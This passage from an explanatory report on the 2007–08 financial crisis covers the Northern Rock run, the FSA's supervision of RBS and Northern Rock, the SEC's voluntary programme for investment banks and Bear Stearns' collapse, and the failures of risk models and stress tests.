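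By 10 September Northern Rock had run out of alternatives to emergency support. It had planned to sell about £5 billion of Granite notes on 17 September, the day its existing wholesale funding would run out, but could not sell any of them to investors. It could not use the Bank of England's ordinary lending either, because that required collateral such as government bonds and nearly all of Northern Rock's assets were mortgages. According to the European Commission, the bank was likely to have to use its stock of liquid assets or sell other assets, probably at distressed prices, and its auditors were worried about whether they could assume it would stay in business. It asked for emergency support before it had defaulted on anything.

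The authorities meant to announce the support on Monday 17 September, which would have given the bank a weekend to prepare its website and branches. Rumours reached the market on Thursday 13 September, and the BBC broke the news at 8.30 that evening. The Bank of England confirmed it at 7 the next morning. The Treasury Select Committee recounts that long queues formed outside branches that day, the website collapsed and customers reported jammed telephone lines. It was the first run on a British bank by its retail depositors since Victorian times.

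Customers had good reason to queue. Deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £35,000 in the bank stood to lose £3,300 if it failed, and could have waited months for the rest. The run ended only after Darling announced on 17 September that the government would guarantee existing deposits. The government later extended the guarantee to new deposits and much of the wholesale debt.

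On 17 February 2008 the government rejected the two remaining private proposals for the bank, one from a group led by Virgin and one from the bank itself. It took ownership on 22 February. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* that nationalisation had offered the best prospect of protecting taxpayers.

### The run that came first

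The queues were the part of the crisis that people saw on television, but they formed after the bank had asked for help. The economist Hyun Song Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, argues that the decisive run took place earlier and out of sight, when professional investors declined to renew their short- and medium-term loans. He compares the bank's funding before and after the crisis:

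| £ billion | June 2007 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitised notes | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Covered bonds | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Other wholesale funding | 26.7 | 11.5 |
| Retail deposits | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Loan from the Bank of England | 0 | 28.5 |

Other wholesale funding fell by more than half. These figures cannot show how much of it left before 14 September, because investors kept withdrawing money after the rescue was announced. The order of events supports Shin's argument better than the table does. The bank reported its funding problem a month before any customer queued, and it needed the Bank of England's support because it could not fund itself in the markets.

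Shin disagrees with the common view that securitisation brought the bank down. Investors in Granite notes could not demand their money early, and in 2006 the bank had to repay only 23% of the notes outstanding at the start of the year, whereas the investment vehicles that failed in August 2007 had to renew most of their borrowing several times a year. He accepts one exception, the batch of notes that the bank could not sell in September. That exception is large, because the bank's plans for the year depended on finding new noteholders. In 2007 its lending grew by £12.0 billion, while notes and covered bonds brought in only £5.6 billion after repayments.

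Experienced lenders stopped funding Northern Rock even though its mortgages were sound. In the standard economic model of a bank run, each depositor withdraws for fear that the others will do so first. Shin thinks this explains only part of what happened, since the credit squeeze hit every institution that relied on the same sort of funding. In his example, a bank loses money on some of its loans. With less capital, it prudently reduces its lending across the board, including to a second bank that has done nothing wrong. If every lender cuts back at once, the second bank cannot find the money elsewhere and suffers a run, even though none of its lenders has changed its mind about the quality of its assets.

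The board's reliance on safe mortgages failed because in August 2007 many lenders were holding on to their cash. The quality of the mortgages mattered to lenders who were deciding where to lend.

### Would two more points of capital have helped?

The example below uses simplified figures for an imaginary bank of roughly Northern Rock's size. In the second column, the bank's capital is 5% of its assets instead of 3%, and it has used the extra £2 billion to borrow less from the markets. Lenders then refuse to renew £15 billion of short-term funding. The example favours the better-capitalised bank by assuming that the £2 billion it no longer borrows would all have been part of that £15 billion.

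| £ billion | Capital of 3% | Capital of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 95 | 95 |
| Cash and government bonds | 5 | 5 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **100** |
| Retail deposits | 25 | 25 |
| Notes and covered bonds | 47 | 47 |
| Short-term wholesale funding | 25 | 23 |
| Capital | 3 | 5 |
| **Total funding** | **100** | **100** |
| Funding that lenders refuse to renew | 15 | 13 |
| Less cash and government bonds | 5 | 5 |
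| **Cash gap** | **10** | **8** |

The extra capital reduces the gap from £10 billion to £8 billion. The result would be the same if the bank had kept its original borrowing and put the new £2 billion into government bonds. If it had lent the money to homebuyers, as a growing bank normally would, the gap would still be £10 billion. To close the gap with capital alone, the bank would need capital equal to 13% of its total assets.

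In June 2007, 2% of Northern Rock's assets was about £2.3 billion. That is less than half the size of the securitisation that failed in September, and about 8% of what the bank owed the Bank of England by the end of the year. Two more percentage points of capital would have been an even smaller amount, because they would have applied to risk-weighted assets. At a 15% risk weight, two points on £100 billion of mortgages is £300 million.

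A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it takes the lenders' refusal as given. A bank with more capital might have kept more of its lenders. Shin's own analysis gives this some support, because he regards Northern Rock's leverage as a main reason for its vulnerability. Measured against ordinary shareholders' money alone, leverage rose from 22.8 in June 1998 to 58.2 in June 2007. Lenders want a bank's owners to have enough of their own money at stake, and they want more when markets look dangerous. If they require 2% of the value of the assets, the bank can have leverage of up to 50. If they raise this to 4%, the maximum falls to 25, and a bank at the old limit must quickly raise new money from shareholders, sell half its assets or do some of each. Northern Rock could not do this with long-term mortgages in a closed market.

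An extra £2.3 billion of shareholders' money would have cut Northern Rock's leverage sharply, to about 27, and might have persuaded some lenders to stay. But by Shin's figures the big American investment banks had leverage of around 25 to 30 at the time, and two of them, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, also failed when they could not renew their short-term borrowing. Shin recommends a limit on leverage in addition to risk-based capital rules, and some form of liquidity regulation, since a bank can survive a run if it has enough cash and easily sold assets, or enough long-term debt.

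## Why did supervisors not correct the assessments?

The best evidence comes from Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), because official records show how the FSA judged its first ICAAP. The supervisors found a serious fault in the ICAAP, obtained a corrected figure, and then set capital guidance below that figure. RBS needed emergency support from the Bank of England on 7 October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion of capital into the bank.

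### How the FSA handled RBS's first ICAAP

RBS sent its ICAAP to the FSA early in 2007, using figures for the end of 2006. Its main fault was the 96% confidence level, which meant that losses could be expected to exceed the bank's capital in one year out of 25. If five large banks in a country all chose that level, one of them would run out of capital every five years on average. The FSA had not prescribed a level for ICAAPs, but it had given banks a BBB credit rating as a reference point, and nearly all the other banks had chosen 99.5% or more.

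At the supervisors' request, RBS repeated the calculation at 99.9%, which raised the extra capital it needed from £4 billion to £7.1 billion. Up to this point the review had worked as the Basel Committee intended, because the supervisors had found an assumption that greatly changed the result.

The supervisors then decided that imposing the higher figure of £7.1 billion would be disproportionate. According to the FSA's inquiry into RBS, they decided this because the figure was much more than the FSA was asking of comparable banks and would have taken RBS well above its requirement under Basel I. The supervisors noted in August 2007 that they would have to explain "why we so massively underestimated the capital impact of the risks" under the old rules.

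Neither reason shows that RBS did not need the capital. Its figure might have been far above those of other banks because RBS was riskier, or because its recalculation was crude. The supervisors could have found out which only by examining the risks. But the FSA panel that oversaw the review mainly discussed the confidence level, and spent less time on the risks that Pillar 2 was meant to cover. The comparison with Basel I was weaker still, because regulators thought those rules measured risk badly and were replacing them.

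The supervisors had compared banks with each other and seen that 96% was out of line. The same comparison then counted against the correction. Comparing banks helps a supervisor spot an unusual one, but if every bank has too little capital, the bank that calculates a realistic figure will appear to be wrong.

In September 2007 the FSA set interim guidance for RBS. The bank had estimated that it needed 7% more than its Pillar 1 requirement. The FSA asked for 10% more, plus a fixed £1.7 billion for the bank's pension risks. The supervisors considered this strict enough to give RBS a reason to improve its ICAAP, but RBS's risk managers noted in October that the guidance was "at the lower end of the range of market expectations".

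The review also left out the biggest risk RBS was taking that summer. RBS was leading a bid for ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, but the FSA chose to assess RBS as it stood before the purchase. The takeover went through on 17 October 2007. The FSA planned an assessment of the resulting risks for the second half of 2008, but the crisis came before it could be carried out.

The FSA's senior managers put the final guidance aside while they pressed RBS to raise capital, and in April 2008 the bank announced a £12 billion sale of new shares to its shareholders. The inquiry team judged the interim figure a reasonable stopgap when Pillar 2 was new to everyone. It thought that guidance based on 99.9% might have made RBS raise capital sooner, though not that this would have saved the bank.

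### The promise not to claw back capital

The FSA had publicly limited its own use of Pillar 2, so its supervisors had less freedom than the Basel text gave them. Banks expected Basel II to lower their Pillar 1 requirements, and feared that the FSA would use its reviews to add the difference back. In May 2007 the FSA promised not to use a Pillar 2 review to "claw back reductions" that resulted from the new calculation.

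This promise had some justification. Banks had spent years building models, partly because they expected safer loans to need less capital. If the supervisor had cancelled every reduction in required capital, banks would have had little reason to measure their risks more carefully.

But the promise removed an important safeguard. Supervisors could still ask for more capital to cover a risk that the formula left out, such as the effect of interest rate changes on ordinary lending. It was much harder for them to object that £1,200 was too little for a mortgage that had needed £4,000 under Basel I, because that would have looked like the claw-back the FSA had ruled out. The FSA did not use Pillar 2 to raise capital substantially, at RBS or across the industry.

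The FSA knew by the end of 2007 that banks' capital positions would weaken under the new rules. In December its executive committee expected the rules to cut the major British banks' capital resources by 13% in total, and thought the banks should rebuild this capital over the next two years. The same month, a joint committee of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA learned that RBS would be very close to its minimum capital level, and the minutes describe some of the figures as "startling".

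British banks were lobbying for softer treatment of certain items in the capital calculation. The FSA's executive committee decided that "the more lenient treatment should be adopted" wherever European law allowed it. One of the resulting changes added £0.84 billion to RBS's best-quality capital for mid-2008 without bringing in new money or making its loans safer.

### The internal audit of Northern Rock's supervision

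RBS at least received the FSA's normal level of attention. Northern Rock did not. In October 2007 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, asked its internal auditors to review how it had supervised the bank from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. The FSA published a summary on 26 March 2008 and listed four failings:

- The supervisors did not press the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed.
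- The supervisors' own managers did not check their work adequately.
- Too few people were working on the bank.
- The FSA did not make proper use of the information it already had about the bank's risks.

Moore (2008) recounts in *The blame game* that until June 2006 the department responsible for Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurance companies. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major firm was also an insurer. Supervisors grouped it with other deposit-taking institutions in February 2007, after most of its rapid growth. Over the whole period they held eight scheduled meetings with the bank, five of them on one day and two by telephone. Seven of the eight were in 2007, and the five largest retail banks averaged 43 each in the same part of that year. The supervisors also did not always keep records of key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches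 reforms*.

In early 2006 an FSA panel reviewed Northern Rock's risks and decided that it merited the lightest form of supervision. The CFO reported that the panel extended the interval between major reviews from two years to three, so the next was not due until 2009. The FSA did not require supervisors to give these panels any developed financial analysis, so a panel could decide without seeing how much more Northern Rock relied on wholesale funding than other banks did. Northern Rock was also the only "high-impact" firm (one whose failure would do serious harm) for which the FSA had no list of actions to reduce its risks. In Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, Sants calls the three-year interval "inadequate".

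Property Week, citing The Times, reported that the fuller version of the audit, released later, showed that Northern Rock had breached the capital rules six months before its collapse and had not told its shareholders. The bank had reported a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007, above the 8% minimum, so it probably breached the higher individual ratio that the FSA set for each bank. The Property Week report is short and second-hand, but if it is correct, the FSA approved Northern Rock's credit models, and the bank announced its higher dividend, within about four months of the breach.

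The FSA's Board blamed the way its staff had carried out its approach. It reaffirmed the approach and added that better supervision might not have changed the outcome. *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), a cable from US Embassy London, reports that executives from several leading British banks instead blamed the system, because it had not moved Northern Rock into a higher risk category as its mortgage lending grew. They also suspected Sants, who had taken over in July 2007, of using the audit to give himself a clean start.

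The later inquiry into RBS supports the bankers on the main point. The FSA's reviewers compared its supervision with that of Northern Rock:

| | Northern Rock | RBS |
|---|---|---|
| Period reviewed | January 2005 to August 2007 | January 2005 to October 2008 |
| Scheduled supervisory meetings | 8 | 119 |
| Departments responsible | Three in succession | One throughout |
| Interval between full reviews | Three years from 2006 | Two years |
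| List of required actions | None after the 2006 review | Yes |

The supervisors met RBS 511 times, including unscheduled meetings, and did roughly what the FSA expected of them, with one exception. They never established how much capital RBS had at the end of March 2008, when it appeared to have fallen below its guidance. RBS still failed, so careless supervision cannot explain its case, although it may explain why nobody challenged Northern Rock's funding earlier.

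### Too few people, working on other things

At the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people and operated in more than 50 countries. In January 2005 the FSA had a team of seven supervising it, with help from specialists elsewhere in the FSA. By October 2007, after the markets had frozen and as RBS completed the largest takeover in its history, the team had shrunk to the equivalent of four and a half people. In June 2011 the team had 23 people.

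Some of the reduction was deliberate. In 2006 the FSA adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", and in February 2007 it merged the RBS team with the one supervising Barclays, another large British bank. One person then covered both banks' investment banking businesses. That person left in September 2007, and for the next seven months a colleague did the work on top of their own job.

Supervisors spent much of their remaining time on Basel II. A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred asset categories and models, and supervisors and specialists had to judge whether they met the standards. RBS's models were towards the weaker end of the range. The FSA expected RBS to meet certain conditions before it first used its models on 1 January 2008, but gave itself until the end of that year to check. The inquiry team concluded that this work had not significantly helped to protect RBS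 or any other major bank from the crisis. Supervisors were examining how a bank calculated the risk of each kind of asset, and spent much less time on its total capital or how soon it would have to repay its lenders.

The FSA's other main priority was a campaign to make firms treat their customers fairly. This was reasonable, since Parliament had made it responsible for consumer protection as well as the soundness of banks, and there had been several scandals over the sale of pensions and mortgages. But the campaign drew the Board's attention away from the soundness of banks, which was the subject of only one of the 61 major topics it discussed from January 2006 to July 2007.

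The FSA gave liquidity even lower priority. In October 2003 it published a discussion paper describing the faults of its sterling stock rule, including that the rule ignored foreign currency. In April 2004 it decided not to proceed with reform, partly because changes to the capital rules took priority. RBS then borrowed heavily in dollars, which the rule did not limit. FSA guidance suggested that supervisors consider monitoring a bank's foreign currency business separately, but for most of the pre-crisis period they did not do so for RBS.

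Supervisors did not closely watch even the part of RBS's liquidity that the rule covered. A central FSA department processed the banks' returns and alerted supervisors to breaches, which worked only if the returns were accurate. In July 2007 RBS itself discovered that it had been reporting some foreign currency liquidity as sterling. The rule required a ratio of at least 100%, and RBS's true ratio had averaged 69% since April 2006, but its returns had shown no breach for more than 14 months. The supervisors followed up the error and read the bank's internal audit report, then accepted RBS's assurance that its overall liquidity was unaffected.

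### Political pressure for a light touch

The FSA relied on a bank's senior managers wherever it could. It asked whether the bank had good systems and controls, and left decisions about strategy to the board. From 2006 it also offered a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision to firms that were well run and dealt openly with the FSA.

RBS received this reward in 2006 and 2007. The number of issues on which the FSA required action fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. The FSA confirmed the reward in a letter of 25 October 2007, saying it could now rely more on RBS's governance and controls. The letter came after the run on Northern Rock, and about six weeks after the FSA's panel had met to consider an assessment that found RBS's ICAAP too weak to use.

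Politicians wanted supervision of this kind. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, called for "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation generally. Two days later Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". *The FSA's Defense Against Blair's Attack on it Shows Why the FSA Failed* (Black, 2015) regards Blair's speech as a call for Britain to win a regulatory race to the bottom.

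Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, replied to Blair in June. He offered the FSA's small staff as evidence of its restraint, rather than arguing that large banks needed close supervision because taxpayers might have to rescue them. Only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, while American regulators assigned many times more to banks of similar importance. McCarthy showed the letter to the FSA's Board, which did not object.

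The National Audit Office also published a favourable review of the FSA in April 2007, and Ed Balls, a Treasury minister, welcomed the review as proof that the FSA was "a world leader in a number of areas". The FSA approved Northern Rock's models two months later.

The inquiry team thought that any proposal for tougher supervision before the summer of 2007 would almost certainly have drawn widespread complaints that it would damage London's competitiveness. This is plausible, but the FSA was writing about itself and had an interest in sharing the blame. Its leaders never tested the claim, because they made no such proposal. Political pressure helps to explain the small teams and the promise about Pillar 2, since ministers wanted fewer burdens on business. It is a weaker explanation for the neglect of liquidity, which the FSA's own managers chose to put near the bottom of the list.

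### Deference or shared beliefs?

There are two main explanations. Supervisors may have seen the dangers and deferred to the banks about how to deal with them, or they may have shared the banks' belief that the dangers were remote.

The FSA's treatment of RBS's commercial property lending is consistent with deference. In 2005 the supervisors identified the size and rapid growth of this lending as a key risk, and considered imposing a cap. They decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's board, and asked RBS to improve its stress tests instead. When progress was slow, they did not reconsider a cap or a higher capital requirement.

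The FSA also sent RBS's chief executive a draft of its 2005 assessment before the board received it. He proposed changes, and the supervisors accepted two that the inquiry team thought they should have refused. One of these changes may have left the board unaware of how worried the FSA was about the bank's corporate lending. RBS had been resisting requests for information, and the FSA had told its staff to improve their poor relationship with the bank. A supervisor trying to win a bank's cooperation has a reason to avoid a dispute about wording or a capital figure.

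Shared beliefs explain the neglect of liquidity better. In the autumn of 2007, RBS's supervisors prepared briefings for the FSA's chairman and chief executive. They recognised that the bank depended heavily on overnight borrowing and would quickly be in trouble if wholesale lenders withdrew. Northern Rock had just shown that this could happen. But the supervisors and their senior managers considered it "very unlikely" at RBS, because few people thought the freeze would spread to the largest banks. RBS agreed, believing that nervous lenders would move their money towards big, well-known banks like itself. The supervisors had reached the same conclusion as the bank, so they did not have to defer to it.

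The belief was also common outside the FSA. Many investors treated high leverage as a sign of efficiency, and regulators around the world considered Basel II sophisticated and adequate. The FSA did not rate any of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008.

The belief that the financial system was stable and the new capital rules were sound also made deference to banks seem safe, since it left little reason to overrule a bank's board or pay for more supervisors. Members of the FSA's Board told the inquiry team that they had broadly shared this view and accepted the focus on consumer protection.

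There are reasons to doubt that shared beliefs explain everything. This is the more comfortable explanation for the FSA, because it spreads responsibility for a mistake over nearly everyone in finance. But the Bank of England had warned about wholesale funding in April 2007, and the FSA's own staff had set out the faults of the liquidity rule more than three years before that. Shared beliefs also do not explain the handling of RBS's ICAAP. The supervisors disagreed with the bank, asked for a new calculation and got one. They held back because the result would have set RBS apart from its competitors and cast doubt on the old rules.

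Both explanations are therefore needed, and they call for different remedies. A larger team with firmer backing from its managers might have insisted on the 99.9% figure or capped RBS's property lending. But it might still not have acted on the overnight borrowing, because its members would probably have thought a loss of funding as unlikely as everyone else did. To address that risk, supervisors would have needed a rule requiring large banks to prepare to lose their wholesale funding in every currency for more than a week, however unlikely the supervisors and the banks thought this was.

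## What happened when US investment banks measured their own risk under a voluntary scheme?

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary scheme for large investment banks, the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme. A bank could use its own models to calculate capital if its parent company let the SEC supervise the whole group. Each member had to be able to survive for a year without new unsecured borrowing (loans without collateral). Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five investment banks that joined, met this requirement and the programme's capital standard, but it ran out of cash within a week in March 2008.

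### Why the banks volunteered

The SEC had long regulated broker-dealers, the companies within each group that trade securities for themselves and for customers. It had no such power over their parent companies. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said in a speech published in May 2008 that no law required the parents to calculate capital or maintain liquidity for the group as a whole.

The programme's five members, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, had two reasons to accept SEC supervision. The European Union was going to restrict their European business unless a home regulator oversaw the entire group. Members could also replace the SEC's standard capital calculation for broker-dealers with a more favourable one that used their own models. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase used the same calculation for their broker-dealers, but the Federal Reserve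 supervised their parent companies. The fullest public account of the programme is the SEC Office of Inspector General's audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008).

A member agreed to:

- calculate a capital ratio for the whole group under the Basel standards, report it every month, and warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below 10%;
- keep enough cash and easily sold assets to get through the year without unsecured borrowing;
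- maintain and document a system for managing its risks;
- report regularly on its finances and open its books to SEC inspectors.

The 10% figure was the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a banking group well capitalised. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme, later insisted that the figure was a threshold for reporting and that the parent companies had no capital requirement.

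### Three monitors for each bank

The programme had about 25 staff. A team of three monitored each bank, mainly by meeting its managers and reading its filings, and seven other people inspected the banks. The FSA had similarly few people supervising RBS. The SEC admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns in November 2005, before its inspectors had finished examining them. In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspections to the Trading and Markets division, which had completed none 18 months later.

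The rules also required each bank's external auditors to report on its risk controls. Trading and Markets let the banks' internal auditors do this work instead. It explained that the external auditors feared legal liability and would have done little more than follow a checklist. The internal reviews may well have been more thorough. But the Inspector General objected that the division had no explicit authority to change the rule, and that external auditors were more independent than internal auditors, who worked for the banks.

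A bank could leave the programme at any time. It would lose the favourable capital calculation and have to satisfy the European authorities in some other way, but the SEC had no separate penalty for leaving. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets acknowledged that this created tension whenever it wanted to impose tougher requirements. AI developers' voluntary commitments raise the same difficulty.

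Accounts conflict on whether the SEC could force banks that stayed in the scheme to raise capital. A news story reposted as Evening Spark's *shrinking capital ratios and growing* (2008) reported that it could not. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets told the Inspector General that it could order a parent company to raise capital or shrink. The division never tried this at Bear Stearns.

### What the staff noticed at Bear Stearns

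Bear Stearns made much of its money by packaging and trading mortgages. Before the bank joined the scheme, SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits, but they did not ask it to reduce them. The division argued that mortgages were the bank's business strategy, which investors and lenders knew about, and that the division's job was to check that the bank measured and controlled the risk. The FSA had given a similar reason for leaving RBS's property lending to RBS's board.

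On that view of the job, the bank's mortgage models needed close attention, because it used them to measure the risk. Albert Kyle, a finance professor hired by the Inspector General, read the notes that SEC staff had made at the time and found that they had recorded many weaknesses:

- The bank's risk managers specialised in complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), while its business was moving further into mortgages.
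- The team that checked models was short of staff, and it sat at the same desk as the traders and the people who built the models.
- Key people left as the mortgage market began to fall. The head of model validation resigned in early 2007, and the bank hired a replacement in September.

At the request of Trading and Markets, the Inspector General removed 136 references from the public version of the audit, including some of the most damaging details. Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked for the audit, published the full text. It showed that the traders' pricing models "rarely mentioned" the risk that borrowers would default, according to Evening Spark.

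Value at risk (VaR) estimates the loss a bank should not exceed over a set period, at a chosen confidence level. Kyle also found that the bank's traders and risk managers used different models, so the VaR figures sent to the SEC measured a different risk from the one the traders thought they were taking. The bank used these figures more for reporting to the regulator than for running its business, which the UK's use test was meant to prevent. Trading and Markets replied that the bank did apply VaR across the whole firm.

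The stress tests had similar gaps. In 2005 the staff saw a list of proposed scenarios for the mortgage market, but Kyle found no evidence that the bank ran them before 2007. In 2006 the staff saw the kinds of risk that would soon produce the subprime crisis when one of the bank's subsidiaries ran into trouble, but they did not press the bank to add a subprime collapse to its scenarios or to own fewer subprime loans. By the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had developed a scenario for a recession led by falling house prices, but by then it was too late to sell many of its mortgage assets because they had lost their value and no longer had buyers.

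Trading and Markets said that the bank had responded to its concerns, for example by reviewing the models for its mortgage holdings between September 2006 and December 2007. Kyle concluded that the bank should have finished the reviews before the subprime crisis broke out in February 2007, and that they were still incomplete when the bank collapsed. Even by the division's dates, the work continued for ten months after the crisis began.

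### A week in March

Bear Stearns had tried to make its funding safer. From November 2006 it replaced unsecured borrowing with secured loans, which were cheaper and which most people in finance thought more reliable. It also built up a pool of cash and easily sold assets far above the $5 billion that the SEC required. Cox gave the figures in the SEC's *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (2008):

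| Date in 2008 | Liquidity pool, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 31 January | 8.4 |
| 5 March | 21.0 |
| 10 March | 18.1 |
| 11 March | 11.5 |
| 12 March | 12.4 |
| 13 March | 2.0 |

Rumours that Bear Stearns was short of cash began to spread on 10 March. According to the Washington Examiner, Cox said the next day that he was comfortable with the capital of the big investment banks. That same day Bear Stearns' liquidity pool shrank by more than a third. Clients moved their money elsewhere, and lenders stopped offering the bank even secured loans on normal terms. On 14 March it received emergency funding from the Federal Reserve through JPMorgan Chase, which agreed to buy it two days later.

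The SEC's liquidity test had not covered lenders refusing to renew secured loans. In testimony published by the SEC in April 2008, Cox told senators that the models used by commercial and investment banks assumed that secured loans would be available in any market, though perhaps on worse terms. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of cash and easily sold assets, $15 billion of unsecured debt due within a year, and $60 billion of secured loans that it renews every day. It passes the one-year test with $5 billion to spare. If lenders then refuse to renew half of the secured loans, it must find $30 billion the next day. The lenders return the collateral, but the bank has to sell it at once.

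So even a rule that made banks prepare for a loss of funding depended on someone's judgement about which funding they could lose. Bear Stearns had partly seen this problem by late 2006, when it was running a 60-day test that did not assume unlimited secured borrowing but did count on its existing credit lines.

### Lack of confidence or lack of capital?

Cox wrote to the Basel Committee on 20 March, four days after the sale, to support its plan to update its guidance on liquidity. He put Bear Stearns' capital ratio at 14.4% at the end of January and an estimated 13.5% at the end of February. He argued that the bank had failed because of "a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital". The unedited audit put the ratio at 11.5% in March, down from 21.4% in April 2006 but still above 10%. The Inspector General did not check the bank's figures independently.

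Like RBS, Bear Stearns had a comfortable capital ratio but high leverage. Its leverage was about 33 to 1, so its capital was only about 3% of its total assets. If both ratios used the same measure of capital, the average risk weight on its assets would have been about 22%. Its actual leverage may have been even higher. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official US inquiry, found that Bear Stearns had temporarily moved assets off its balance sheet to reduce its reported leverage, a practice its former treasurer called "window dressing".

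The Inspector General doubted that capital and confidence could be separated so clearly. Investors had been demanding higher and higher interest rates to hold the bank's unsecured debt, which was partly why it had turned to secured loans. Judged by those rates, the bank had too little capital for its business, whatever its Basel ratio. Yet Kyle found no evidence that SEC staff had pressed it to raise more capital before March 2008.

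Kyle also thought the bank had understated some of its risks. Bear Stearns managed two hedge funds that collapsed in June 2007. It had lent to one of them against mortgage assets that were hard to sell, and the fund had little else to repay it with. If the assets lost value, the bank would take the loss, so Kyle argued that it needed at least as much capital as if it owned them. Trading and Markets replied that the collateral was worth more than the loan and that the capital charge had exceeded Basel's requirements.

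The division called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and had treated their informal notes as conclusions, and that nobody had interviewed the bank's managers about critical points. It compared itself to someone who builds a ten-foot levee when the international standard is eight feet, then faces a fifteen-foot surge. The Inspector General answered that his auditors had talked to the division every week for five months, and that the division had ignored two sets of written questions. The division still agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

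The Inspector General did not try to establish what caused the collapse, so the audit cannot show that more capital would have prevented it. The staff could not have been expected to predict the surge, but the levee comparison leaves out the fact that they had already recorded faults in the bank's mortgage models and had not made sure the bank fixed them.

### Did the 2004 rule raise leverage?

Many people blamed the programme for more direct damage. In The New York Sun's *Ex-SEC Official Blames Agency for Blow-Up*, Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argues that the 2004 rule change led to the failures of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. The popular version of this argument, repeated by the blog This Modern World, is that the change let the five banks raise their leverage from 12:1 to as much as 40:1.

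This version is wrong about the old rule. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause* (2012) cites the journalist Bethany McLean's explanation that 12 to 1 was only an early-warning level for smaller broker-dealers. Their actual limit was 15 to 1, and the calculation excluded large amounts of debt. Since 1975, the big five's broker-dealers had instead needed capital of at least 2% of certain items, mainly money that customers owed them, and the 2004 rule left that minimum unchanged. Both limits applied to the broker-dealers, whereas Bear Stearns's leverage of 33 to 1 was for the whole group, which had no SEC limit before 2004.

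The rule did change how a broker-dealer allowed for possible losses on the securities it owned. Under the standard method, it deducted a fixed percentage of the securities' value from its capital. Suppose the deduction on $1 billion of bonds is 6%, or $60 million. If the broker-dealer uses its own model and estimates the risk at 3%, the deduction falls to $30 million, and it can use the other $30 million to support more trading. The change could therefore have allowed some extra borrowing, but not nearly enough for a jump from 12 to 40.

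A better criticism is that the SEC set no leverage limit for the parent companies after it gained oversight of them in 2004, although US commercial banks had one. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets argued that such a limit is crude, because it treats a government bond and a risky share alike, and that it encourages banks to move risks off their balance sheets. These drawbacks are real, but a simple limit would have given the SEC a check that did not depend on the banks' models.

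### The end of the programme

On 26 September 2008, the day after the audit was completed, Cox announced that he was closing the programme. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" because the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority. By then the SEC had almost no banks left to supervise under the programme. Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

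Cox put much of the blame on Congress for not giving the SEC the legal powers it needed. This explanation has some support, since Kyle thought the staff had behaved as though they could not demand more capital from a bank whose ratio was above 10%. But the SEC did not need new powers to finish its inspections before admitting a bank, or to follow up on the faults its staff had found. In the UK, where supervision was compulsory, the FSA still did not act on RBS's overnight borrowing.

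## Why did models and stress tests miss the extreme losses?

Banks' models and stress tests missed the extreme losses for four main reasons. First, banks calculated risk from data on unusually calm years. Second, many models treated extreme losses as much rarer than they are. Third, each bank modelled itself alone, so it left out the losses that follow when many banks sell assets or stop lending at once. Fourth, banks tended to test themselves against scenarios they would survive.

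Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave three explanations in his 2009 speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. The first was "disaster myopia", the tendency to underestimate the risk of disasters that have not happened for a long time. The others were "network externalities", the risks that banks pass on to each other, and misaligned incentives.

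### Data from calm years

To calculate value at risk (VaR), a bank can take the price moves from each of several hundred past days, work out how much each day's moves would make or lose on the securities it owns now, and rank the results. With 500 days of data, the 99% one-day VaR is roughly the fifth-worst result. If that is a loss of £10m, the bank expects to lose more than £10m on about one trading day in a hundred. Regulators let banks use VaR to calculate their Pillar 1 capital for market risk, with a multiplier to allow for errors in the model.

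A bank's estimate of extreme losses depends on the period its data cover. John Gieve (2009), in *Seven Lessons From The Last Three Years*, a speech on leaving the Bank of England, described nearly 15 years of continuous growth, low inflation and falling unemployment before the crisis. Haldane compared the decade to 2007 with records going back to 1857. The standard deviation of annual growth in the British economy was 0.6 percentage points in the decade to 2007 and 2.7 over the long run. The choice of period also affected the FSA's once-in-25-years stress test. In the worst of the 25 years before 2007, output fell by 1.4%, but the average once-in-25-years fall in the long record was 3.8%.

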